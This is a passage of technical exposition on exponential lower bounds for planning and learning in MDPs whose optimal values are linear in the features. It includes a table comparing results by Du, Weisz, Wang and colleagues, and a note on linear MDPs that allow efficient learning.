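Having fewer actions doesn't necessarily remove the difficulty. In *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021) proved an exponential lower bound even when the number of actions grows only polynomially with d and H. For a small, fixed number of actions, they gave a polynomial algorithm when transitions are deterministic but left the case of random transitions open.

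The next table gives the conditions of each lower bound. The letter c stands for a positive constant, which differs from row to row.

| Result | What is linear in the features | What the agent can do | Number of actions | Samples needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, values | Values of every policy, with an error of up to δ of order √(H/d) or more | Knows all transitions | 2 | min(2ᴴ, exp(dδ²/16)) |
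| Du and colleagues, policies | The best policy, exactly and with a clear margin | Knows all transitions | 2 | min(2ᴴ, 2ᵈ) |
| Weisz and colleagues, 2020 | Optimal action values, exactly | Uses a simulator | Exponential in d | min(exp(cd), c2ᴴ) |
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | Optimal action values, exactly, with a constant gap | Plays episodes from the start | Exponential in d | 2 to the power c·min(d, H) |
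| Weisz and colleagues, 2021 | Optimal action values, exactly | Uses a simulator | At least min(d^¼, H^½) | 2 to the power c·min(d^¼, H^½) |

These MDPs are artificial, and some of the bounds matter only when the number of features, d, is large. In the construction by Wang and colleagues, the number of actions is about exp(d/288), which is only about 32 when d is 1,000. The results show that a guarantee for linear bandits doesn't extend to MDPs just because the optimal values are linear, but not that typical tasks are exponentially hard.

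Stronger assumptions make efficient learning possible again. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in the features, so the agent can learn from every step how the next state depends on those features. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) cites algorithms for linear MDPs whose regret is of order d√(HK) when each reward is at most 1/H, even if the transitions vary from step to step. A one-step test can't check the assumption about transitions, so an agent whose features predict rewards very well in a bandit may still lack the features it needs to learn a longer task efficiently.
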